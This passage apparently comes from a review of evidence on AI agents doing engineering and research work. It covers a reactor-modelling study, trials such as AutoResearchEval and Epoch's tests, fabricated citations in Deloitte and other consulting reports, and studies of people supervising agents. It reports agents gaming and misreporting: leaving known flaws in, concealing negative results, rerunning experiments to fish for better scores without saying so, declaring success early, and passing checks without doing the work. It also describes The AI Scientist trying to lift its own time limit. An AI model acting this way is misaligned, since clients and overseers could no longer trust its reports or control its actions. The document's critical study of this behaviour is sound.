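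There is little evidence for dividing the advice this way. Codex defended wrong results in both of its runs, and Claude made a thousandfold error in a molar mass. Codex also got equations wrong. It began Stage 4 with an approximation that holds only for small changes in density, although the gas's density falls by about three quarters on the way to the heated zone. An engineer using either assistant should check both the numbers and the equations.

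### One operator, one reactor

The study follows one person working on one reactor. That person also classified the failures, without an independent reviewer, and could classify only the ones that were noticed. Any false summit the researcher missed would still be in the final models.

The hours recorded for the two assistants are not comparable. Chiang and He recorded about 7 hours at the keyboard for the Codex run without literature, and 23 to 25 hours for Claude, which included waiting for usage limits to reset. Codex also switched from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 during that run, so the newer model may account for some of what happened in Stage 6.

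The final models passed verification tests, but nobody has validated them. The reactor's dimensions and operating conditions came from the group's earlier experiments, and the results broadly agree with those experiments. But the reaction constants are estimates, and the assistants proposed the etching constants without a published source. In Codex's run without literature, the original deposition constant was 53 times too small to produce visible growth, and the corrected value was chosen because it looked plausible. Chiang and He therefore present the results as illustrations, not as predictions of growth rates.

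*Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes a project that went further towards validation.

In that project, a developer used Codex with GPT-5.4 to model how deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, escapes from tungsten, and refined and calibrated the model using laboratory measurements. The model reproduced the main trends in those measurements but not all the peak shapes and heights. This comparison did not test the model on new data.

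Newer models have since replaced the ones in the reactor study, but they are not always more reliable at this work. When Song and colleagues had models write MOOSE files along with a statement of the intended physics, 57% of GPT-5.4's runnable files violated the specification. The newer GPT-6 Sol did worse, while GPT-6.1 Terra did better, at 30%. The team ran all three with reasoning switched off and gave them one attempt per problem, so an engineer using the same models as agents might see fewer errors.

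## Trials of complete assignments, from question to report

Five trials published in 2026 gave agents whole assignments, most running from an open question to a finished report. The agents handled most of the programming and often noticed what was wrong with their results, but tended to write up the results anyway. Most of the trials come from machine learning research, where an agent can run every experiment on a computer, so the findings may not fully apply to work that needs a site visit or a laboratory.

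### The assignments and the graders

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, had a chain of six agents write machine learning papers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, ran "shadow evaluations", in which they gave an agent the research question behind a paper that was not yet public and one of that paper's authors graded the agent's answer. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, built AutoResearchEval, a set of tasks from seven scientific fields.

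The research group Epoch AI ran the other two trials. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether agents could invent a training method for language models. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested agents on work that Epoch's staff do.

| Trial | Assignment | Graders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trehan and Chopra | Four papers, from idea to manuscript | The researchers, then a conference's three AI reviewers and one human | Three failed and the conference accepted one |
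| Kirgis and colleagues | Two papers, each on an unpublished question, in six days | An author of each original paper | Both rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 |
| Fei and colleagues | 100 questions from published papers, each attempted by eight agents | An AI judge looking for 45 failure patterns | About 16 patterns per run |
| Owen and Bye | A training method as good as one in a recent paper, using 3,000 hours of GPU time | Epoch staff | At best 15% of the paper's improvement |
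| Hong and colleagues | Office tasks such as planning research and designing graphics | Epoch staff, using their standards for employees | The best agents met 65% of the criteria |

Epoch published a further round of its office test in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Hong and colleagues point out that the agents may have met the easier criteria, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it, so a score of 65% does not mean that an agent saves 65% of the work.

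The one accepted paper in the table is weaker evidence of autonomy than it looks. People chose which four ideas to pursue and toned down the paper's claims in two rounds of editing. The experimental conference required AI systems as first authors, and the human reviewer rated the paper a borderline accept. Trehan and Chopra used models from 2025, which newer models have surpassed.

A different weakness of the shadow evaluations is that the two graders may have marked harshly. They knew an agent had written the papers, had already answered the same questions in their own way, and are coauthors of the study. But the agents' own AI reviewers raised many of the same objections, and a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness produced nearly all the same failures.

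### Flaws the agent found and left in

In AutoResearchEval, agents received a summary of what earlier research had established and what it had left unresolved, and then worked alone through to a final report. The last step was self-verification. The AI judge read the code, logs and data from every run as well as the report. These were some of the most common failures:

| Failure | Share of 800 runs |
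|---|---|
| The agent finds a critical flaw but reports its conclusion unchanged | 82.5% |
| The report overclaims and conceals negative results | 78.1% |
| The method does not support the conclusion | 77.5% |
| The code differs from the method in the report | 72.1% |
| The agent takes a shortcut, such as a test that could not fail | 69.0% |
| The report omits critical limitations | 62.2% |
| No run supports a claim in the report | 60.5% |

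An agent forecasting heating and cooling loads discovered that its baseline, the simple forecast used for comparison, was broken. One line of code would have fixed it, but the agent left it unchanged and opened the abstract with a wrong claim.

Fei and colleagues explain this by saying that an agent's review of its own work only adds more text, and nothing in the harness requires the agent to change the report in response. They suggest that the harness could reject a report until the agent changes either the result or the claim. This would be a stage gate, but they did not test one.

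A gate of this kind would help only when the agent had written the problem down. In the groundwater job, a harness could hold back a report if the log recorded a failed calibration. But it could not detect that the agent had never considered a second source of solvent, because the log would contain nothing about one to compare with the report.

The 82.5% figure is less certain than some of the others. On 50 runs that experts had also labelled, the judge found 81% of the failures they had marked, and the experts agreed with 85% of the failures it reported. But the experts had refined the list of patterns on those same 50 runs, which probably made the agreement look better than it is. Fei and colleagues are also less confident about the patterns that involve an agent's judgement, including this one. A mismatch between the code and the report is easier to confirm because both files exist.

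They conclude that the models caused the failures, not the harnesses, since the same patterns appeared in all eight combinations of model and harness. But the design cannot separate the effects of the two, because no model ran in more than one harness and six of the eight ran in Claude Code.

The strongest models made up results less often. The judge found made-up results in 3 of 100 runs for Claude Opus 4.8 and 36 of 100 for Qwen3.7 Max. But unsupported claims were about equally common in all eight systems. Literature searches similarly produced few fabricated citations but many unsupported ones. Fei and colleagues doubt that stronger models will remove the unsupported claims, because catching one takes no special ability. It requires comparing the report with the files from the run, and nothing made the agents do that.

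Before reading the report closely, a reviewing engineer can search the logs for problems the agent mentioned, then check whether and how the report addresses each one. This requires the firm to receive the logs along with the report.

### Success declared too early

Trehan and Chopra found that their agents repeatedly reported success when experiments had clearly failed. In one case, the agents tested a hypothesis even though the baseline was performing 95% below its established level, which made any comparison meaningless. The agents judging the results had relied on optimistic summaries written during the experiments instead of the raw logs, so their evaluations were too optimistic as well.

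The agents also changed the method when it became difficult. One plan combined a model of an uncertain environment with a search through possible future actions. After only 1% of the training steps, Claude Code replaced the search with a simpler, more familiar method and described the replacement as more efficient. A paper based on that run would have reported a different idea from the one the researchers had approved.

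Newer models make related mistakes. In Epoch's office test, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and limited how much text they could produce. The limit was so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. The equivalent in the groundwater job would be reporting that a well is clean when the laboratory never analysed its samples.

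The agents in Owen and Bye's trial inflated their results in a less obvious way. Training a language model involves chance, so identical runs get slightly different scores. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol repeated nearly identical runs, which allowed random variation to make a useless method look better. If the scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the true level.

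The transcripts show that both models recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. An engineer reading either report would have had no reason to ask how many runs the best one was chosen from.

Kirgis and colleagues looked for this behavior and found no significant cases. Their agents started with ambitious claims, dropped them as the experiments failed and supplied code to reproduce every result in the paper. The difference may be that Epoch's agents had a metric to improve, while the agents in the shadow evaluations had to satisfy a reviewer. In AutoResearchEval, too, agents with an explicit target sometimes met it without doing the work. But agents in that study commonly concealed negative results in general, so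 the target cannot be the whole explanation.

### Caveats in place of new work

The agents in the shadow evaluations could send their drafts to their own AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, and to three outside reviewing tools. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds. The agents responded to serious objections by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but kept the same data and methods.

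One of the two questions asked for a way to detect when new data no longer resemble the data a model is suited to. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal was useful. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". The agent's AI reviewer had also pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed statistics does not rule out others. Trying more statistics was an obvious response, and the agent could have afforded it, since it finished with 59% of its $3,000 budget for model use unspent.

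Kirgis and colleagues think part of the trouble was that the AI reviews listed fatal problems among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents also relied too heavily on the most lenient tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also warns against trusting that tool on its own. The stricter reviewers' accuracy is unclear too, because both of the agents' papers deserved rejection, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

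Caveats can make a weak report look careful. The grader of the other paper, on the personas that language models adopt, found it so "dense and heavily hedged" that it hid what the agent had done. In the groundwater job, an agent might write only that the arrival time is sensitive to the organic carbon fraction. That would be true, but the client would still not know whether the solvent arrives in 11 years or 47. For each caveat, a reviewer can ask whether a soil sample or another run would have removed it.

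### First attempts kept and key findings missed

Both agents in the shadow evaluations stopped exploring early. The one studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It had intended to compare three methods, but the first gave some positive results and it ignored the other two. The other agent rejected its ideas one after another based on small experiments. Agents began with their most ambitious idea, so rejecting ideas too quickly left them with the weakest.

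Kirgis and colleagues had expected this from pilot runs and tried to prevent it. Their harness barred the agents from writing the paper for the first 48 hours, unless a second agent judged that they had explored enough. The exception defeated the purpose, because such a restriction is of little use if another agent can lift it on a judgement that agents are known to make badly.

In November, Hong found the same reliance on first attempts among the newest models. On research tasks, these models also reused existing ideas and had difficulty identifying the key findings. They chose their own output over better human work when comparing the two, so asking a model which of two drafts is better may not help.

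A run in AutoResearchEval shows how an agent can know what matters and still work on something else. The task was to recover physical properties from measurements in six separate problems. The overall score was the average improvement over a reference method, so a negative number meant doing worse than the reference. After four attempts, the agent's scores were

(0.93 + 0.50 − 2.38 + 0.50 + 0.38 − 12.1) / 6 ≈ −2.03

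The −12.1 came from a problem about flow through a porous material, similar to calibrating a groundwater model. The agent identified it in its log as the dominant problem. After one failed attempt at it, the agent used its remaining effort to raise the 0.38 to 0.79, which improved the average by 0.07. Recovering 3% of the loss on the porous-material problem would have improved the average by the same amount.

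Poor selection also affects how the report reads. The persona paper had no figures in its main text, while the original authors' paper had 15. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which would have led to rejection without review. In Epoch's office test, Fable 5.1 produced a crowded chart despite receiving many examples of the house style, while a staff designer given the same task drew a simple one. An engineer can fix a crowded chart quickly, but a report that gives a minor result as much space as a decisive one is more dangerous, because a busy client may act on the minor one.

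### Where agents did well

The shadow evaluations also provide some of the better evidence for what agents can do. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and used hundreds of hours of GPU time without help on the research itself. When four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, an agent found and fixed the fault. The only technical problem the agents could not solve was a bug in the harness. Before the trial, 9 of 11 collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The agents' literature reviews impressed both graders.

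Epoch removed a basic charting task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates basic charting. In the November round, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

METR tracks models' improvement by their time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kinniment and colleagues report that the horizons of public models on tasks with checkable answers have risen from about an hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly software, and a 50% success rate is far too low for unattended engineering work.

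Three analyses bear on how to read these numbers:

- Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for an AI hardly rises between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.
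- ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less stable, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.
- Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons, estimated from a general index of model ability, with the task lengths that OpenAI and Google report from their own work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

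An engineer can therefore trust the speed of improvement more than any statement that a model can do a job of a given length.

OpenAI's figures come from real work that its researchers delegated to agents. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the result, but even by its estimate, more than half of these tasks failed or needed a person.

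Physics calculations gave the strongest result. In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations that would each typically take a leading expert up to a day. Astra got 49 final answers right, at an average cost of under $3. The graders first marked several of these 49 wrong, but then found that the errors were in the human solutions.

Agents can also be good at choosing experiments. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5.5 design experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended machine learning tasks, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. They compared it with the best attempt on each task from 24 recruited experts, and found that Opus 5.5 used computing for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently.

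### Engineering in wider tests of professional work

Several large tests include engineering among other professions. GDPx, for example, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, hardware design and materials science. Its developers built the tasks with 14 specialist data suppliers. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall in late November but rated it poor at software engineering. The overall ranking is therefore a bad guide to performance in any one field, so a firm choosing an agent for circuit design would need separate results for chip and hardware design.

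Agents' Last Exam covers a wide range of occupations. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports pass rates on it of 23.8% for GPT-5.5 in Codex and 22.8% for Fable 5 in Claude Code, counting only the tasks Fable 5 answered itself. Newer models have replaced both.

The Remote Labor Index is closer to consulting because it uses real freelance projects, including computer-aided design and architecture. Human judges compare each agent's result with the work a client paid a professional to produce. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Fable 5's work was at least as good as the professional's on 15.8% of projects. The rate was 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 2.5% for the best agent when the index launched. These rates combine design and architecture with work such as animation and audio, so they don't show how often agents fail at engineering drawings.

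### Does a checkable answer explain the results?

A common explanation is that agents do best when someone can check the answer and worst when someone has to frame the question. One reason to expect this is that developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easiest when a program can do the marking. The physics calculations fit this explanation well, as do METR's tests of judgement, in which models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America. Hong and colleagues also found that agents did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones.

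But checkability alone does not explain several results. A computer could score Epoch's training task, yet the agents achieved little of the improvement in the original paper. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training could not fully match it either, so having the idea was only part of the difficulty. Nearly every model in Hamdi and colleagues' tests failed to write the Specht shape functions, which have an exact answer. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks in writing code to serve models to users, although code is usually easy to test. These two kinds of task may differ in difficulty for other reasons.

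Choosing experiments takes judgement, and Opus 5.5 did it more efficiently than the experts. In the shadow evaluations, the original authors supplied the research question, and the agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' own initial ones. The agents went wrong later, when they had to decide whether a small experiment was enough to abandon an idea and whether a bad review meant starting again.

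An agent can also pass an answer check without doing the assigned work. One task in AutoResearchEval was to learn the solutions of an equation from examples, but the accompanying notes stated the exact solution, sin(πx). The agent submitted that formula without reading the examples, and its error was close to zero. A program that compared answers would have passed it, but the client would have received no method for solving another equation.

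When an engineer decides what to delegate, it matters both whether a program can check the final answer and whether evidence found during the job might call for a change of plan. For example, a calibration might fit only after the agent drops two wells. The agents in these trials usually continued with their original plan at such points.

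## Errors found in reports after delivery

Since 2025, clients and outsiders have found serious errors in reports that consulting firms had already delivered. Most of the public cases are outside engineering, and the best-documented ones concern welfare, health care and council staffing. It is unclear from published accounts whether staff used an agent or a chatbot. The cases are still useful because they show which mistakes the firms' reviewers missed and who eventually noticed them.

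### The Australian welfare report

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte to review whether an IT system that automates penalties for welfare recipients, such as pausing their payments, worked as intended. The contract was worth A$440,000, and Deloitte's 237-page final report was dated 4 July 2025.

Emails that DEWR later released under freedom-of-information law show that an official had looked at the footnotes before delivery. On 1 July, the official sent Deloitte a list of "formatting issues" that included broken links. Three of the links led to missing pages, and the rest had stray spaces in the address. The sources behind those three links were real. The references later found to be wrong gave a publisher or journal but no link, so clicking through the footnotes could not have exposed them.

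DEWR published the report on 14 August, according to Region, an Australian news site. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, read a passage citing a book by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. He had never heard of the book, and its subject was outside Crawford's field. Rudge recalls thinking that the book was "either hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret" (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*).

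Journalists then put a series of errors to DEWR:

- Deloitte had cited the nonexistent book six times, with different page numbers, and a second nonexistent book by Crawford once.
- It had cited a nonexistent article on social security by another academic, Carolyn Adams.
- It had given a real article by Terry Carney the wrong title.
- It had quoted a judge's words from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order in a 2019 case about welfare debts. The order contains no such words and no such paragraphs.
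- It had misspelled the judge's name and given the case the reference number of an unrelated migration case.

In *Deloitte's Citation Situation & GPTZero's Citation Solution*, Shmatko, Esau and Cui counted more than 30 problems among the report's 141 citations, including 19 hallucinations. Their company, GPTZero, sells a citation checker, so it benefits from publicity about such errors.

Deloitte's explanation changed over the next two weeks. On 22 August, it drafted a press statement attributing the problem to "a few titles" that did not fully match their sources. In a letter that evening, it told DEWR that the errors were only in the footnotes and reference list. Five days later, a journalist asked about the invented quotation, which was in the main text.

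On 2 September, Deloitte told Australia's Department of Finance that staff had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. DEWR had agreed to AI only for analysing computer code. It complained that nobody had told it about AI's role in the errors, and noted that Deloitte had admitted its staff did not follow the firm's policy on telling clients about AI use.

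DEWR demanded that Deloitte repay the final instalment. The Finance Department told a Senate hearing that Deloitte had refunded A$97,587, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). That is about 22% of the contract's value. In a letter of apology on 14 October, Deloitte (2025) accepted responsibility for the fact that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

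The report needed correcting twice. The first corrected version, dated 26 September, removed more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes, according to an *Australian Financial Review* article copied in the AI Incident Database. It also disclosed some use of AI, but in its accompanying letter, Deloitte described this disclosure as covering the agreed work on code and did not mention the citations. Karp, a journalist at the *Australian Financial Review*, reported that this version contained new citation errors. DEWR replaced that version in February 2026, according to the web page where it hosts the report, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

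### The health workforce report in Newfoundland and Labrador

In May 2025, a Canadian province released a 526-page Deloitte report on its shortage of nurses and doctors, for which it had paid nearly C$1.6 million. In November, a local news outlet, the Independent, found that the report cited papers that do not exist and credited real researchers with work they had not done.

Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, describes one false reference that named Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing professor, as an author. Tomblin Murphy said the paper does not exist and that she had worked with only three of the six other listed authors.

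Deloitte Canada said it had used AI only "selectively" to support a small number of research citations, not to write the report. It stood by its recommendations and promised to correct the references. No refund had become public by late November 2025.

According to the Independent, Deloitte drew on the false papers for conclusions in its cost-effectiveness analyses. These analyses compare what a measure costs with what it achieves, so an invented study of, for example, how many nurses stay after receiving a bonus could change which measure looks like better value. It is unclear from the published accounts whether Deloitte used a number from any of the false papers in a calculation.

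### Whether the findings were unaffected

Deloitte made the same defence in both countries. In a note in the revised Australian report, it wrote that the updates "in no way impact or affect" the report's content, findings and recommendations (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Deloitte to pay money back to Albanese government after using AI*).

This is plausible for the Australian report's technical findings. DEWR had asked about an IT system, and Deloitte analysed the system's code, interviewed people and read internal documents. Citing a nonexistent law book does not change what the code does. DEWR also continued to act on the recommendations. But the interview records and internal documents are on file and not public, so a reader who had stopped trusting the public references could not check the rest.

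The defence is weaker for the legal and policy arguments. If the writers had relied on a real source and garbled its title, Deloitte could have corrected the title and left the argument alone. It did this with Carney's article. For the other works, it had to find different sources:

| Original reference | Deloitte's replacement |
|---|---|
| Six passages, on pages 45 to 125, of a nonexistent book on welfare and the rule of law | One real chapter on law and machines, with no page numbers |
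| A passage in a nonexistent book on administrative discretion | A whole edited book on executive power |
| A nonexistent article on lessons from the social security system | A real article on the structure of the information commissioner's office, and another on regulation |

Janina Boughey, a co-author of the chapter on law and machines, looked at how Deloitte had used two of the replacement chapters. She says in another *Australian Financial Review* article held by the AI Incident Database that the chapters "don't provide support" for one citation and "might provide support" for two others, though only in a general way. To her, the statements did not seem to come from reading the work.

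A supporting source found after a claim is made can show that the claim is true, but not that the writer had a good reason to make it. According to Boughey, at least one of the replacement sources did not even support its claim.

Deloitte cited Carney's article in recommending a more modular system. Correcting the article's title did not settle whether it supported that recommendation. A journalist pointed out that Carney argues against "excessive restricted conditionality", meaning overly rigid conditions on welfare. Deloitte replied that flexible modules would allow more individual treatment, so the conflict was "largely academic". The two positions may be compatible, but compatibility does not make Carney's article evidence for a modular system.

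Replacing a faulty reference can leave a wrong number in place. Suppose the groundwater report gives the organic carbon fraction as 1% and cites a survey that does not exist. A firm could find a real survey of topsoil that also reports 1%, correct the footnote and say that the findings have not changed. The report would still predict that solvent takes 47 years to reach the well, when the true carbon fraction might give 11 years. To correct the report, an engineer has to remove the unsupported value, find the value that the right evidence supports, and rerun the model.

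### The dispute over Wellington's staffing report

In August 2025, the chief executive of Wellington City Council in New Zealand commissioned Deloitte to look for savings. The report cost NZ$435,000 and came out that November. In it, Deloitte estimated that the council had 330 excess staff. RNZ (2025) reported potential savings of up to NZ$79 million over three years.

The errors in this case are in the data and arithmetic. Wong (2026), in *Mayor*, reports that Deloitte double-counted current employees with vacant roles and used three-year-old employment data from the Taxpayers' Union, a lobby group. A paper that went to a council meeting in late August 2026 set out further errors:

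- Deloitte counted every employee at a full-time salary, whatever hours they worked.
- It overstated staffing expenses by NZ$21.5 million.
- It assumed that any role with "project" in its title duplicated another job.

For example, the council pays NZ$40,000 to someone who works half-time in a job with a full-time salary of NZ$80,000, but because of the salary error, the report would have counted NZ$80,000. The council paper called the assumptions behind the 330 figure "inherently flawed" and gave 284 as a more accurate number, before allowing for other assumptions that might also be wrong.

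These findings come from the council, which is not neutral because the report recommended cutting its workforce. Deloitte stands by the report. In the statement Wong quotes, it said it was satisfied that the conclusions reflected the work and its professional judgement, but it did not address the individual errors.

There is much less evidence for the separate claim that AI wrote parts of the report. On 1 September 2026, the mayor, Andrew Little, said in a radio interview that AI had written "large chunks" of it, but he did not identify them or explain how he knew. Deloitte said that it uses AI-enabled tools "where appropriate" and that a person must sign off any findings. Even if Little is right, that would not show that AI caused the counting errors, because an analyst with a spreadsheet could easily have multiplied the number of employees by a full-time salary.

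Whoever made the errors, someone could have found them by comparing the report's staffing costs with what the council had paid. When the report appeared, the PSA (2025), a union that opposed the cuts, pointed out that its fine print said the assumptions needed validating and that nobody should rely on them for decisions. As with the heavily hedged papers in the shadow evaluations, the caveat did not substitute for the missing check. News coverage repeated the savings figures, and nine months later the council was still working out what was wrong with the staffing figures.

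### Withdrawn marketing reports

EY, KPMG and PwC also had problems in 2026 with reports they had published to promote their own expertise. EY's Canadian firm withdrew a study of loyalty scheme fraud after GPTZero found that more than 70% of its 27 citations were fabricated, broken or wrong. The study gave $200 billion as both the size of the loyalty points market and the value of unredeemed points, according to National Technology News' *EY withdraws AI-generated cybersecurity report after fabricated citations found*. EY said the study was unconnected to client work.

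KPMG removed a report on AI agents after UBS, the UK's National Health Service and others said that its descriptions of how they used AI were untrue or misleading. GPTZero concluded that the report contained AI hallucinations, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*, and KPMG began its own investigation. PwC published faulty reports to attract consulting work in the Middle East, according to The Irish Times' *PwC published ‘thought leadership’ reports marred by AI hallucinations* (2026).

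Marketing reports may get less review than paid work, so these cases are poor evidence about what clients receive, but their errors resemble those in the two government reports. Unlike a fabricated citation, the KPMG case involved false claims about real organisations, so searching for an organisation's name would not have revealed the error.

### Environmental and engineering documents

*Beyond the hype* (Schramm, 2026), a presentation to environmental professionals in May, is the account closest to engineering. Schramm works with reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act, the US law that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions. According to Schramm, agencies are already receiving AI-generated documents with fabricated citations, incorrect references to regulations, and generic text that does not describe the site.

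The presentation names no agency, project or document and gives no count, so it cannot show how common the problem is. It does identify an error that citation checks would miss. Schramm includes a sample paragraph about wetlands that calls them important four times and says mitigation will make the impacts "less impactful". The paragraph has no citations and no clearly false statements, but it is so generic that it could describe any wetland in the country.

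A groundwater report could have the same fault if it explained why solvent moves more slowly than water, which is true at every site, but never gave the carbon fraction measured at this one. A reviewer can look for such passages by asking which ones would stay the same if the report were about a different site. An incorrect reference to a regulation is more serious, because the engineer may have tested the design against the wrong limit.

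Flood studies, traffic assessments and geotechnical reports usually go to a client or a permitting office. A reviewer who finds an error there can send the document back without publicity. The prominence of welfare and health reports in the public record is therefore not evidence that engineering reports contain fewer errors.

### Why the public record is skewed

How an error comes to light depends heavily on who can recognise it:

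| Error | Who noticed | What they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent book in the Australian report | A legal researcher | Familiarity with a colleague's work |
| Nonexistent papers in the Canadian report | Journalists and a supposed author | A search, or knowledge of one's own publications |
| False claims in KPMG's report | GPTZero and the organisations described | Knowledge of how those organisations use AI |
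| Part-time staff counted at full-time pay in Wellington | The council | Its own staffing records |

Outsiders did not have the records to check the Wellington salary figure, and they would rarely have the input files to find a wrong boundary condition in a groundwater model.

Suppose that 100 published reports contain a fabricated reference and another 100 contain a wrong calculation. If outsiders notice 20 of the fabricated references and one of the wrong calculations, fabricated references will look 20 times as common, although the two errors are equally common. Nobody knows the real detection rates.

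Publicity also skews which errors are found. Outsiders can read a report that a government puts on its website, but most engineering reports never become public. Journalists and companies with a product to sell, such as GPTZero, also give well-known firms more attention than small ones.

Some of the bias is in the opposite direction, because people may blame AI for ordinary mistakes once they know a firm used it. People misnumbered reports and misspelled names in citations long before they used AI to format them. The files that DEWR released include a check of every footnote in the Australian report. Many of the entries marked for review have only minor problems, such as a wrong year or a document that has since been updated. The check is also inconsistent. Five footnotes cite an ombudsman's report as "Report No 3" when it was No 2, and the check flags three of them but accepts the other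 two.

The number of sound AI-assisted reports is unknown too. In October 2025, a partnership with Anthropic made Claude available to more than 470,000 Deloitte staff. Nobody has published how many of them use it for reports, or how many of those reports are free of serious errors. A handful of bad reports could come from a very low failure rate, or from a high one if readers seldom detect the errors.

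The errors that are easiest to detect, such as fabricated sources, may be becoming rarer. Deloitte wrote the Australian and Canadian reports before mid-2025. In the 2026 tests of literature search, agents that search the web fabricated few sources, though unsupported citations were still common. If firms adopt such agents, outsiders could find fewer errors even if the calculations and arguments are no better. To measure the failure rate, a firm would have to pick delivered reports at random, including those nobody has complained about, and pay an engineer to redo the work.

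## Studies of people supervising agents

When software does not catch an agent's mistake, a person has to notice it. In experiments, people who checked AI output missed many errors, including errors in their own field. The share they missed varied widely, and few of the experiments involved engineers.

### The gap between a goal and what the agent does

Passi and Singh's primer, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, is based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. A team there tests whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do ordinary laboratory tasks in a way that scientists would accept. The team runs the agents under fixed conditions and examines the outputs and logs afterward, rather than watching the agents continuously.

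Passi and Singh use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what the user asked for and what the agent did. The gap can arise when the agent plans the work or when it carries out the plan. One of their examples is The AI Scientist, a research agent from Sakana AI. When an experiment exceeded the time limit set by the developers, the agent tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster.

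Passi and Singh argue that a person can catch such failures only under four conditions:

- Knowledge: the person understands what the agent can do and how it tends to fail.
- Observation: the person can see the agent's assumptions and intermediate steps as well as its result.
- Control: the person can restrict the agent's tools and data, or make it ask before certain actions.
- Intervention: the person can stop, correct or undo the work in time.

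Intervention depends on the other three, since a pause button is useless to someone who cannot tell that anything is wrong. In the groundwater job, an engineer could have the authority to reject a calibration but never learn that the agent had chosen the carbon fraction. Developers of the systems Passi and Singh observed had put most of their effort into intervention, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a readable account of what the agent did.

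### One fly for the whole group

In one of the laboratory's tasks, the agent had to use video of fruit flies near a small LED to compare how fast the flies moved with the light on and off. The laboratory calculates averages for each fly, then averages across the flies. The agent's figures fell within the team's tolerance, so a check of the output alone would have passed them.

The team then reviewed the agent's steps and found that it had used a single fly, whose track had many labels, to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group average. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

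Suppose five flies speed up by 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 mm/s when the light comes on. The average is 4, and an agent that used only the middle fly would also get 4. Any other fly would give an answer that is off by 2 or 4. The single figure also doesn't show that one fly did not react. Running the same code on a second group of flies would probably expose the shortcut, because one fly is unlikely to match the average in both groups.

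The team caught the shortcut by post-hoc auditing, or reviewing an agent's work after it has finished. An audit can take a lot of reading. Passi and Singh cite a study by Epperson and colleagues in which five agents worked together to answer a trivia question about which two US presidents' birth cities are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. A person reading 240 words a minute would need half an hour to get through them, and would still have to work out why the agents made each choice.

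Asking an agent to explain itself is quicker than an audit, but Passi and Singh call it a poor substitute because the explanation may be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

### Labels that are one frame off

Supervisors can also monitor an agent while it works. Ryo showed Passi and Singh how he would do this with an agent that labels each moment of a fly's walk as "stance" (a leg is on the ground) or "swing" (the leg is in the air).

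Tracking software records the position of each of a fly's leg tips in every video frame. The agent converts the positions to speeds, smooths them, and labels each leg as planted below 20 mm/s or moving above it. The labels are meaningful only while the fly is walking, so the agent also has to align them with a second file that marks the walking periods.

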